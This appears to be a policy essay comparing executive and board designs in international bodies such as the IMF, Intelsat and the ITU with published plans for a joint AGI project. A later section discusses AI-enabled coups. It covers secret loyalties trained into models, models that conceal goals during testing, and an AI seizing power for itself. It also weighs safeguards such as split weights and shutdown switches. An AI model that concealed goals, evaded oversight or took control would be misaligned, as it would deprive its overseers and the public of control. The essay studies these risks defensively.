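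The 2018 survey is weak evidence on its own, because only 59 Board members and advisers (29 percent of those asked) answered it. Directors also compete with management for influence and may exaggerate how badly they are losing. Most of them still called the Board effective, and 90 percent of the senior staff who replied said they consulted directors early. But Kim and colleagues relied mainly on interviews, and the complaints closely match those made ten years earlier.

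The managing director is not a dominant ruler in the strict sense, because the Board has to approve the loans and could end the appointment at any meeting. In practice, though, the governments that choose the managing director also have the most votes, so a managing director who keeps their support has little to fear from the rest of the Board.

### Intelsat and its manager

In Intelsat's early years, one member had a majority of the votes and close ties to the manager. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project, describes how this came about. In 1962 the US Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that would work with other countries to build a global satellite system. Telecommunications carriers and the general public each had half of its shares and six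 of its 15 board seats. The US president appointed the other three board members.

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. A committee of the members governed it, and Comsat managed the satellite system. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones, which gave the United States more votes because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

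Forethought gives the initial American share of the votes as 60.1 percent. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because shrinking 60.1 percent by 17 percent leaves 49.9 percent. A starting share of about 61 percent would give the 50.5 percent minimum.

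A permanent majority would have let the United States decide everything, so the agreements required extra votes for fourteen kinds of important decision.

| Decision | Votes needed | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|
| The fourteen listed kinds | The American votes plus 12.5 percent | The United States with at least one European country |
| Those on satellites, budget, contracts and launches, after 60 days without agreement | The American votes plus 8.5 percent | The United States with Canada, Japan and Australia |
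| Everything else | A majority | The United States alone |

If the European countries acted together, they could delay a launch or a contract for 60 days. After that, the United States could go ahead if it persuaded Canada, Japan and Australia, whose combined share was exactly 8.5 percent. This rule is clever because it gives the minority time to bargain without letting it block the project forever.

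The extra votes restrained the United States but did little to restrain Comsat. The other members could refuse to approve something, but they could not give Comsat orders or replace it as manager unless the United States agreed. If Comsat had favoured American suppliers, for example, the Europeans might have blocked a contract for a while, but they could not have forced Comsat to change its practice without American votes.

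That could have happened. Comsat was a private company, and 12 of its 15 directors represented the carriers and the public, so its interests differed from the government's. It was created partly to keep AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a satellite monopoly. The members also had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data, which is more than many boards get, so they could find out what the manager was doing even if they could not stop it.

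According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Perhaps Comsat behaved well, or perhaps the others saw no point in opposing a country that could nearly always win in the end. The arrangement was effective. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, less than a year after the signing, though it had a head start because Comsat had ordered the satellite before Intelsat existed. It reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing.

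The allies' best protection was that the arrangement was temporary. In return for their consent in 1964, they obtained a promise of new negotiations in which every member would have a say. These opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted until May 1971. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis of the text, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

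They capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. Intelsat's own staff took over management from Comsat after a transition that ended in 1979. The new structure had an assembly with one vote per country and a board of governors whose seats depended on members' shares. The board could remove a director general for cause on its own authority. The United States still had great influence, since under a simple majority rule the others would have needed more than five sixths of the remaining votes to defeat it. But it could no longer use its votes to protect a manager whom everyone else wanted to remove.

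The American negotiators had expected to lose influence later, and they accepted this in return for control over the early choices, above all which type of satellite to build. Because the agreements set a date for new talks, the allies got a fairer organisation, but only after the United States had made the decisions it cared about most. If the interim agreements had lasted until the members voted to replace them, a change would have required the United States to vote to give up its own majority.

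### The ITU gives up a college

Few international bodies have replaced a collegial executive with a single director. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, did so in the 1990s.

The college was the International Frequency Registration Board, created in 1947. According to the ITU's *International Frequency Registration Board (IFRB), 1947-1993*, it had eleven members at first and five from 1967. They were full-time radio experts who served as "custodians of an international public trust", not as representatives of their countries. A government that wanted to use a frequency sent the Board a notice. The Board told other countries, which could object, and entered the frequency in a master register if it complied with the international Radio Regulations. Because radio waves cross borders, a bad decision could let one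 country's stations drown out another's.

In 1989 the ITU's members asked a committee from 21 countries to review the whole organisation. Its report, *Tomorrow's ITU* (1991), summarises the case for a college well. The committee wrote that it would be difficult to let one director rule on frequencies and interpret the regulations, because such rulings can affect countries' sovereignty.

It nevertheless proposed to abolish the full-time Board, because the work had changed. In the early years the members had examined the notices themselves. Since then they had written so many rules and technical criteria that staff could handle most notices routinely with the help of a computer. The Board approved the vast majority of what the staff put before it. A forthcoming simpler version of the Radio Regulations would leave the Board with even less to do.

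The committee also thought a single director would manage the staff far more efficiently than five people could. Part-time board members would each cost less, so the board could have nine members instead of five and represent more regions. The committee considered a still larger board whose members would take turns sitting in panels, but rejected it because different panels might decide similar cases differently.

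A conference in Geneva adopted the plan in 1992, and the first nine-member Radio Regulations Board took office in January 1995.

| | Full-time board | Director and part-time board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five, working full time | Nine part-time, twelve after a decision of 1998 |
| Routine entries | Board approves the staff's findings | Elected director issues them under rules the board has approved |
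| Rules and interpretation | Board | Board, working from the director's drafts |
| Disputed cases | Board | Board, on appeal |
| Staff | A secretariat assisting the board | A bureau under the director |

The reformers gave the director the work for which a college has few advantages and left the rulings that touch on sovereignty to a group. Their promise that effectiveness would not suffer was a prediction.

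One objection is that the director drafts the rules, prepares the meetings and serves as the board's executive secretary. A board that meets for a few weeks a year and gets its papers from the person it supervises will probably not overrule that person often, which would be a serious weakness in many organisations.

It probably matters less at the ITU because governments do some of the supervising themselves. The ITU's *Radio Regulations Board (RRB), 1994-present* lists appeals against the bureau's decisions among the board's duties. A country that loses a frequency has a strong reason to complain, and its engineers can compare the decision with published rules. Member countries also kept the arrangement and enlarged the board, which suggests they found it tolerable. This kind of check would be much weaker if those harmed could not tell what the director had done.

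### Five elected heads

Besides the director of radiocommunication, the ITU's member states elect a secretary-general, a deputy and the directors for standardisation and development. Duque González and Othman (2001), in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)*, found no other UN organisation that elected five such officials. The two inspectors, from a UN unit that reviews how its agencies work, thought the system had created "a managerial vacuum".

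The five officials meet in a committee that must try to reach unanimity. If a majority does not support the secretary-general, he may decide on his own responsibility, but he must report the decision in writing to the governments on the ITU's Council or leave the matter for the Council's next meeting. The inspectors wrote that this made it unclear who was accountable. Their main example of the harm was a proposal for one senior official to coordinate work on mobile telephony, which the committee delayed because it could not agree, even though the subject needed quick decisions in 2000.

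Some officials replied, reasonably, that five elected heads provide checks and balances. A secretary-general cannot fire a director whom the members elected, so the directors can object without risking their jobs, which European commissioners cannot do. The rule on written reports also seems better than the inspectors acknowledged, because it lets one person break a deadlock and ensures that the governments hear about it.

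But dividing power at the top did not produce much freedom below. Duque González and Othman heard frequent complaints that the secretary-general delegated too little. He signed too many documents, and he both approved and certified spending, two jobs that organisations normally keep apart. The directors complained that they lacked control over their own budgets.

The inspectors recommended that the members elect only the secretary-general, who would consult them before appointing the other four officials. Most UN agencies do something similar. However, the secretary-general had suggested the inspection, and the staff in his secretariat and in the directors' bureaus held clearly different views. The reform would have made the organisation easier to run by making four independent officials depend on the fifth. The members did not adopt it, and in 2022 they again elected all five.

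### When boards fail

A board that seldom meets cannot supervise much. The ITU's full membership met once every four years, for four weeks, and the inspectors Duque González and Othman found that elections took up too much of that time. Its Council of 46 states met for about two weeks a year, and its committees on finance and staff had neither the time nor the documents to do their job properly. The inspectors suggested replacing these committees with a single one of 10 to 15 members with financial and administrative expertise, which would meet for a week before each Council session.

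Frequent meetings do not help a board keep a director in check if routine business fills them, as happens at the IMF, whose board meets for 400 hours a year. Discussion also gets worse once a board has more than about twelve members, according to research on company boards cited by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. A small committee with a clear task, such as checking the accounts, would probably supervise a director better than another hundred hours of full board meetings. Members of the IMF's board have been reluctant to set up such committees because none wants to be left out.

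Boards also fail when they know only what the director tells them. The Independent Evaluation Office is one of the better remedies. Its head serves a single six-year term, so he or she has no reason to shape the findings to win reappointment, and the Board has endorsed about 85 percent of the office's recommendations. But evaluators look at what happened years ago, and a review cited by Kim and colleagues found that the follow-up needed strengthening. To catch a director's misconduct while it is happening, a board needs auditors who report to it directly and employees who can approach it without their boss's permission.

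Divided members are harder to deal with, because no rule can make rival governments want the same thing. A director needs the support of only enough members to prevent a dismissal. On a board of 35 with one vote each, 12 loyal members are enough if dismissal takes two thirds of the votes. If it takes a simple majority, the director needs 18. Where one member has most of the votes, as in early Intelsat, that member's support is enough.

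This is an argument for making dismissal easy, but easy dismissal can also be used unfairly, as it was against José Bustani, whom the chemical weapons organisation removed at American insistence. A director who can lose the job over one unwelcome decision may end up serving the most powerful member. Intelsat's later rule was a reasonable compromise, since its board could dismiss the director quickly and on its own, but only for cause.

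## Who would run a joint AI project under existing proposals?

Forethought modelled its plan for a joint AI project on Intelsat, but the plan has no counterpart to Intelsat's director general. Only a few of the other published plans give any detail about the person or group in charge from day to day.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree to train the most advanced AI models only inside the project or with its permission. Every country that provided more than 1 percent of the investment would have a seat on a board of governors. Companies and individuals could buy equity but would get no votes.

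A country's votes would depend on its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, roughly those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. The remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages to new members, companies and individuals. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them even if all the other members voted against them.

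In practice it would probably have more than 52 percent of the votes, because some of the equity would be non-voting. The figures below assume that the 10 percent for countries in good standing does carry votes.

| Who has bought the 23 percent for sale | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 67.5% |
| Companies and individuals only | 67.5% |
| Half companies and individuals, half countries | 58.8% |
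| Countries only | 52.0% |

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The United States could at first make these alone too, unless the threshold is two thirds of all equity, including shares that nobody can vote. It would lose this power once other countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points for sale. The proposal leaves unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. If it does not, the American share of the votes would start at 78 percent.

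Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second condition that would prevent this. A major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), so any four founders could block one. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, since the whole proposal is openly provisional, but it matters because no other voting rule would restrain the United States as much. Under the draft, the same two thirds of the votes could also amend the treaty.

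The two versions also differ in which decisions they list as major. Both include the basic constraints on how the AI should behave, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The draft treaty adds several more, including the choice of company, the exclusion of would-be members, and enforcement of the project's agreements. Neither list includes the budget or senior appointments, so the United States would decide those.

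The draft's only sentence on management has the project contract one or more companies to develop AGI. Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The draft names no director or executive college and has no rule for dismissing anyone. The company's chief executive, whom its own board hires and fires, would presumably have daily control.

Choosing the company is a major decision, but the draft does not specify whether ending its contract is one too. In either case, the other members could not remove the company without American votes, just as Intelsat's early members could not remove Comsat. If ending the contract is an ordinary decision, the United States could also replace the company alone.

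### Why give one country so much power?

Forethought would have the United States run most of a joint project, mainly because this is more feasible. The United States already leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to a joint project is one that it dominates completely. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefits of a joint project come from giving other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions. Having the United States run everything else would also make the project faster, because it would be less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

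One government can decide faster than nine, but the American governor would presumably follow the president's instructions, so one person outside the project could determine every ordinary decision in it. Forethought recognizes the danger of a dictatorship in the leading country. Its main safeguards, which include shutdown switches, split model weights and the two-thirds rule, let other founders refuse to go along but don't let them run the project differently. The draft treaty also calls for constraints that keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, which would address the danger more directly if developers can make them hold.

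Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary. The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years may be far too long. Forethought thinks that if AI progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. A country that controlled such a project would have little reason to renegotiate.

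### A European director

Ursula von der Leyen has called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes what such a project might look like. The project's first members would be European states and Canada, and it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years.

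Each country would have one political representative on a Member Representative Board, which would have to approve each representative by a supermajority. Votes could depend partly on investment. Major decisions could require a weighted supermajority, and a representative of the European Commission might break ties. The board would appoint an Executive Director and could replace them. It would receive quarterly reports but stay out of daily operations.

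The Executive Director would work with four other directors, for research, infrastructure, security and operations. Petropoulos and colleagues make the five "collectively responsible for all internal decisions", but the Executive Director could overrule, appoint and dismiss the other four. The project would therefore have a single head with a management team rather than a college. The Executive Director would have more power over the other directors than von der Leyen has over the other commissioners, because she has only one vote among them.

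Petropoulos and colleagues want a strong director because they fear political interference. Governments that controlled the money for individual research programmes, for example, might favour those that helped their own industries. Their model is the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets strategy and a director general runs the agency. They also point to DARPA, the American military research agency, whose performance they say fell as its bureaucracy grew.

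Two boards of independent experts would watch the director. One would audit the organisation on strategic matters and publish some of its findings. The other would advise the member states on whether to scale up or release a model, and would check that staff followed the safety rules. The member states would therefore not depend on the director for all their information. But the experts could not block anything, so the member states would have to act on what they learned.

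The plan sets no term of office for the director and no threshold for dismissal. If replacing the director counted as a major decision, a minority of the votes could keep an unpopular director in place. The plan also calls for a "Responsible Governance Plan", which would add checks and balances at points agreed in advance as AI grows more capable. One passage requires both the member states and the Executive Director to approve it, but another leaves final approval to the member states. Under the first version, the director could veto new limits on the director's own power.

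In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also want to give managers fairly wide discretion. They would like middle-sized powers to develop frontier AI together, without depending on the United States or China. They think lengthy consensus processes have held back some earlier multinational projects, and they recommend "operational autonomy for appointed leadership" under the oversight of member states. The memo does not name the leader's post or set out voting shares, and leaves such choices to the founding members.

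Leaving the choice of executive to the founders is reasonable, but it could be risky if the project starts small. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies that would begin with a pilot project, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Governments might not think hard about who runs the pilot, and the same person could still be in charge when it is the only project left.

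### A company with shareholders around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world buy their shares. He prefers this to creating a new international body. The host country, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from developing or selling something dangerous.

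Ordinary company law already covers much of what the other proposals leave out. Shareholders elect a board, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Bostrom suggests strengthening this arrangement with a board that meets more often than usual and has more resources for internal oversight.

The board's control over the chief executive would depend on who held the votes. In Bostrom's illustration, the company has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If one share in every thousand were in the top class and the rest in the lowest, the top class would have 1,000 votes for every 999 in the lowest. A founder who owned the whole top class could then elect the board with a thousandth of the shares. Bostrom would prefer votes to be spread widely, but also mentions that special share classes can let founders keep a large degree of control when a company goes public.

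One argument for a company is that investors and courts already understand property rights, whereas a new treaty body would be untested and slow to set up. Bostrom also thinks that rules cannot keep up if AI advances very quickly. A government cannot run a military campaign by issuing regulations, and has to rely on commanders in the field. Similarly, much of the development of AGI would require "executive discretion by competent decision-makers", and the results would increasingly depend on the values and ability of the people in key positions.

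This is the best argument for a strong executive in any of the proposals, but it also supports being able to remove one quickly. An army can relieve a field commander the same day, whereas a government could remove the head of a private company that quickly only if it had agreed on such a power in advance. Bostrom also wants governments to promise investors a good deal of independence for the company.

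### An expert board for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) deals with a project run by the United States government alone, but a joint project could borrow parts of the design. A civilian-led board of technical experts would decide whether it was safe to continue. Congress would make the board's decisions binding, unlike the advice scientists gave during the Manhattan Project.

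The board would vote before and after each model's main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and whenever the model was to get more access to data or computers. Each time, the technical staff would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. A simple majority would be enough for less risky decisions that the board could later reverse.

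Stopping the project would be much easier than continuing it, which would need many people's agreement. The president could order an immediate halt, and any worried staff member could trigger a short one, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. This arrangement works well if stopping is the safe choice, but it would be harder to defend if a reckless competitor were only a few weeks behind.

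Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the board out of strategic decisions, partly to stop it from becoming too powerful. The board's experts would judge whether a model was safe to use, and the government would decide what to do with it. A president could therefore use a model the board had judged safe to gain power, and the board would have no authority to object. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a government project could concentrate power but treats the problem as outside the report's scope. In a joint project, the members would also have to decide who would fill the president's role.

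### Two executive councils

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) comes closest to proposing a collegial executive. The report was written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. It describes a treaty organisation under the United Nations that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international research programme.

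Its General Assembly would elect an Executive Council to lead operations, with members from leading AI nations, companies and, in rotation, other regions. Members could serve at most two three-year terms in a row. The organisation's four main bodies would be the assembly, the council, a scientific board and an ethics commission, and they would not include a director-general.

In the assembly, countries with advanced AI would start with 100 votes each, a middle group with 50 and the rest with 25. The first two groups would get extra votes for technology or population, and companies and civil society would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two thirds of the votes. No member or coalition could have more than 40 percent, to prevent domination. Taken literally, this cap would make critical decisions impossible, because any group large enough to pass one would be a coalition with more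 than 40 percent. Christoph probably means permanent blocs, but it would be difficult to tell a bloc from countries that happen to agree.

The council's voting rule is unclear. Christoph first has it decide by qualified majority, to avoid the gridlock that vetoes cause, but later refers to its "usual consensus requirement". Consensus would give every member something close to a veto, which was the main objection to Khrushchev's troika.

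The emergency powers are more original. The chair and at least two deputy chairs could together order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems or restrict computing worldwide, and the full council would review their decision within 48 hours. Three people can confer by phone in minutes, and none of them could act alone. A separate rule would let two thirds of the "available" members adopt emergency measures, subject to review within seven days. That rule is easier to abuse, because a chair could call a vote when opponents were hard to reach.

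The clearest rules for a director-general are in a plan to stop the most advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. A Director-General would head a technical body that enforced limits on AI training. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them at any time.

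The council acts by consensus. If that rule covers recalls, either country could keep a Director-General whom the other no longer trusted. But each could also veto the technical body's decisions, so a Director-General who lost one side's confidence might keep the job and be able to do little in it. This arrangement is close to what the Soviet Union wanted at the UN, and it has a similar drawback, since either government could veto a stricter limit on AI training as easily as a looser one.

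Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the Director-General can immediately tighten or otherwise change certain limits if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

### What the proposals leave undecided

| Proposal | Who decides | Who manages | Threshold | Who can dismiss the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Board of governors, with votes by equity | One or more contracted companies | Simple majority; two thirds for major decisions, plus six of nine founders in the summary | Not specified |
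| Petropoulos and colleagues | Member Representative Board | Executive Director, with four other directors | Weighted supermajority for major decisions | The board, by an unspecified majority |
| Bostrom | Company board; host government can block | Company management | Ordinary company law | Company board |
| Hastings-Woodhouse (United States only) | Expert board on safety, government on strategy | The board and officials of the executive branch | Supermajority to pass a checkpoint | No rule in the section on the board |
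| Christoph | General Assembly | Executive Council | Two thirds for critical decisions in the assembly | No rule in the section on structure |
| Scher and colleagues (a halt, not a joint project) | Executive Council | Director-General | Consensus | Executive Council |

The gaps in the last column matter more if the project has no competitors. If a company's chief executive abuses the position today, staff and customers can move to a rival, which they couldn't do if the project had a monopoly. An early proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, called for a single central facility and a moratorium on all other development of the most advanced AI. Forethought also wants at least a temporary monopoly.

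Most of the proposals concentrate on a few large decisions, such as whether to train or release a model. A manager also makes many smaller decisions, including how to divide computing power among research teams, whom to choose as head of security and which employees may use the newest model before its release. Together, these can give the manager a great deal of power. Petropoulos and colleagues assign them to the Executive Director. Forethought's draft does not mention them, so the contractor would make them unless the United States intervened.

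Internal use of AI may be the most important of these. An unreleased model that can do the work of thousands of experts could help a manager write persuasive reports for the board, identify wavering members or plan a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse requires the board's permission before anyone uses a new model internally. Forethought makes deployment a major decision but does not say whether that includes use by the contractor's own staff. If it does not, the chief executive could use a new model internally without asking any of the governments that paid for it.

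## Which designs make it hardest for one person to take control of a joint AI project?

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed a lot of help. Gabriel Terra's coup in Uruguay depended on armed men and officials who obeyed him, and a director-general who defied a board would need staff willing to keep working. Because these people can refuse, warn others or leave, they restrain a leader even where the written rules are weak, but AI could remove much of that restraint.

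### What AI could change

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a leader with capable enough AI would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or engineers, because AI systems could do their work. A leader could openly replace staff with systems that obey only the leader. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty, which later models might inherit if that model helped build them. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

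Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) asks whom an AGI would obey when its written principles were unclear or somebody wanted to change them. The most obvious answer is the project's governing board. In a private company, the AGI might instead obey the chief executive, which would probably lead to rule by one person. Even if the AGI formally answered to the board, the chief executive could outwit the directors, collude with them, or start ignoring them once AGI existed. Forethought therefore prefers a project under several governments, because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

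A board may also meet too rarely to keep up with the project. The IAEA's board meets about five times a year, and a lot could happen between meetings if AI systems did the work of thousands of experts. In the most extreme scenario, an AI improves itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but thinks nobody has thoroughly rebutted it.

There are good reasons for doubt. Forethought accepts that the first project to build AGI may gain no lasting advantage, because progress may hit bottlenecks or competitors may soon catch up. It also thinks a private company is the developer least likely to end up in power, because its government has far more force and can monitor the company and step in. The director of a joint project would face several such governments, but this protection is much weaker if the person taking control leads the host government.

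A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could hardly use other people to control it. An AI with its own goals might then take power for itself. This risk might deter a prudent usurper, but usurpers are often imprudent, and a failed attempt could be worse for everyone else than a successful one.

### How many people must a usurper control?

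The calculation about would-be abusers on Uruguay's council of nine also applies to a usurper who tries to gain control of members. Suppose the usurper has a one-in-ten chance of controlling any one decision-maker, whether by bribery, threats, persuasion or deception. The probability of controlling a single head is again 0.1, and the probability of controlling a simple majority of nine independent members is about 0.0009.

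A higher threshold makes the usurper's task harder, but also makes it harder to pass measures the project needs. Suppose each member would support such a measure with probability 0.8. The last column of the table covers a usurper who already runs the project and only has to avoid dismissal. It assumes that dismissal takes the same number of votes and that the usurper has no vote on it.

| Votes needed | Usurper controls enough votes to act | Needed measure passes | Usurper controls enough votes to block dismissal |
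|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Five of nine | 0.0009 | 0.98 | 0.0009 |
| Six of nine | 0.00006 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| Seven of nine | 0.000003 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Three of three | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Nine of nine | 0.000000001 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

A nine-member college that needs five or six votes to act does better than a single head on every count. If it needs seven votes, it is less likely than a single head to pass a needed measure. Three people who must all agree, as in Khrushchev's troika, are about as hard to capture as a simple majority of nine but only half as likely to act when they should.

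Dismissing the director therefore needs to require fewer votes than releasing a model. If all nine members must agree to remove a director, one loyal member can block it, and a director trying to take control will probably have one.

Forethought makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. Leaders of democracies who want authoritarian rule are fairly unusual, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random.

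These results depend heavily on the assumed probability of winning over each member. If AI made persuasion so effective that this probability rose to 0.3, a usurper would win over a simple majority of nine members with probability 0.099, and the college would be no safer than a single head was at the original figure. The probability of winning over at least six of the nine would be 0.025.

### When the members are not independent

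Suppose the chair of the nine has picked three of the other members, and they always vote with the chair. If the chair turns out to be a usurper (again with probability 0.1), the chair starts with four votes and needs only one of the five remaining members. The probability of getting at least one is 0.41, so the overall risk under simple majority rule is about 0.04, more than 40 times as high as with independent members. If the chair picks all eight other members this way, the risk is back to about 0.1, the same as with a single head.

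Control of information does similar damage. An added one-in-a-hundred chance that a single false report deceives all nine members at once raises the risk under simple majority rule from 0.0009 to 0.0109. Requiring six votes instead of five lowers it only to 0.0101. A second source of information then helps much more than a higher threshold.

AI could make this problem worse without anyone intending it. Board members will want an AI model to summarise long technical papers. If they all use the project's own model, whoever trained it can influence all of them, and even an accidental error in a summary will mislead the whole board. Members could reduce the risk by using models from different developers. However, different models tend to make some of the same errors, and if the project had a monopoly on the most advanced AI, the other models would be weaker.

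Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several other sources of information. Board members would have the same access to data centres, records and staff as contractors working on site. One team would audit the project's safety practices, and a second team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the size of those risks. Employees could also dispute a decision anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to try to resolve the dispute. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure with a three-person panel.

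All of this assumes that the project does what its members vote for. A director who controls the computers may not need any votes.

### Splitting the model weights

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights of the project's models and giving each founding member a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed.

A standard way to do this is to encrypt the file and split only the key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as *y* = 5 + 2*x*, and gives each member a different point on it: (1, 7), (2, 9) or (3, 11). Any two members can draw the line and read off the key. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single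 point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six of nine members, the project would use a random curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

Splitting the decryption key among the countries physically enforces the voting rule. A director who ignored the vote could not read the encrypted file, and neither could a thief who stole one country's share.

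Splitting gives much weaker protection once the model is running, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. Whoever controls those computers can then use the model and may be able to copy it. The weights also exist in usable form throughout training. Splitting is therefore most useful for models that are waiting for approval or that the project has shut down. Forethought proposes it only "if technically feasible".

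It could also block urgent action. If hackers attacked the project and its best defence were a locked model, six governments would have to produce their shares before anyone could use it. Any four founders could block this by refusing, and if four lost or destroyed their shares, the key would be permanently lost. A backup copy of the key would prevent that loss, but whoever held it could bypass the other members.

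### Shutdown switches

Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to shutdown switches in the data centres, mainly in case the United States tries to take full control after the project creates AGI.

Each government could use its switch without a majority, so a usurper would have to control or deceive all nine to be safe from a shutdown. But one government could also stop the project because it panicked or was misinformed. If each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly using its switch in a given year, the chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown that year would be 37 percent. A government could also threaten to use its switch in a quarrel over something else, such as its share of the profits.

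Combined with split weights, the switches would let one founder stop a model and any four founders keep it locked. This would restrain the United States very strongly. It would also strongly tempt four smaller countries with a grievance to keep a model locked, and it would give the United States a reason not to sign.

Remote off switches are hard to combine with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse would cut the data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft, which rules out a remote switch. Under this proposal, the American president would instead order a halt through a designated member of staff, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people.

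In a joint project, one person in that position would be a weak point, especially if the director had appointed them. The founders could station their own officers in each building and let any one of them cut the power. But soldiers could remove the officers, and a shutdown would not stop a copy of the model running somewhere else.

### Whom may the AI obey?

Splitting control of a model's weights and switches does little to limit how a director uses the model day to day once it is running. For example, a director might ask it which board members are short of money. A human assistant might refuse the request or report it, and developers could train the AI to do the same.

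For the most consequential actions, the AI could require proof of authority. For example, it might refuse to give anyone new access to the weights unless six members had signed the order with their own cryptographic keys. Forethought's draft treaty would prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. It suggests obedience to the governing board instead, which is a clear improvement on obedience to a director. But the AI would then obey whoever controls the board's votes, which for ordinary decisions in Forethought's plan would be the United States alone.

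Limits of this kind may be the most valuable of the technical safeguards, because they could replace the human refusals that automation removes, but they are also the hardest to verify. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested and can conceal their goals, so a model with a secret loyalty might pass every test. Anyone who controls training could also remove the limits in the next version, so the board would have to supervise changes to the model as closely as its release.

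An AI that refuses to help one person seize control may also refuse a director who has a good reason to act alone, such as an emergency that can't wait for others to respond. The project could reduce this problem by letting the director alone order the AI to stop, or to take a few defensive steps agreed in advance, while requiring more signatures for anything that expanded the AI's access or powers.

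### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The nonprofit board had authority over the whole organisation, and most of its members held no shares. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work. The four remaining directors were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

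The dismissal lasted four days. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and took Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever had changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman under a new board, and he regained his seat on the board the following March.

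More details emerged in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went to trial. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she also described a pattern of resistance to the board's oversight. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls that the outside directors asked him to collect screenshots to support his complaints, so the board was relying on one of Altman's subordinates for evidence against him. Sutskever had been worried for about a year before the board acted.

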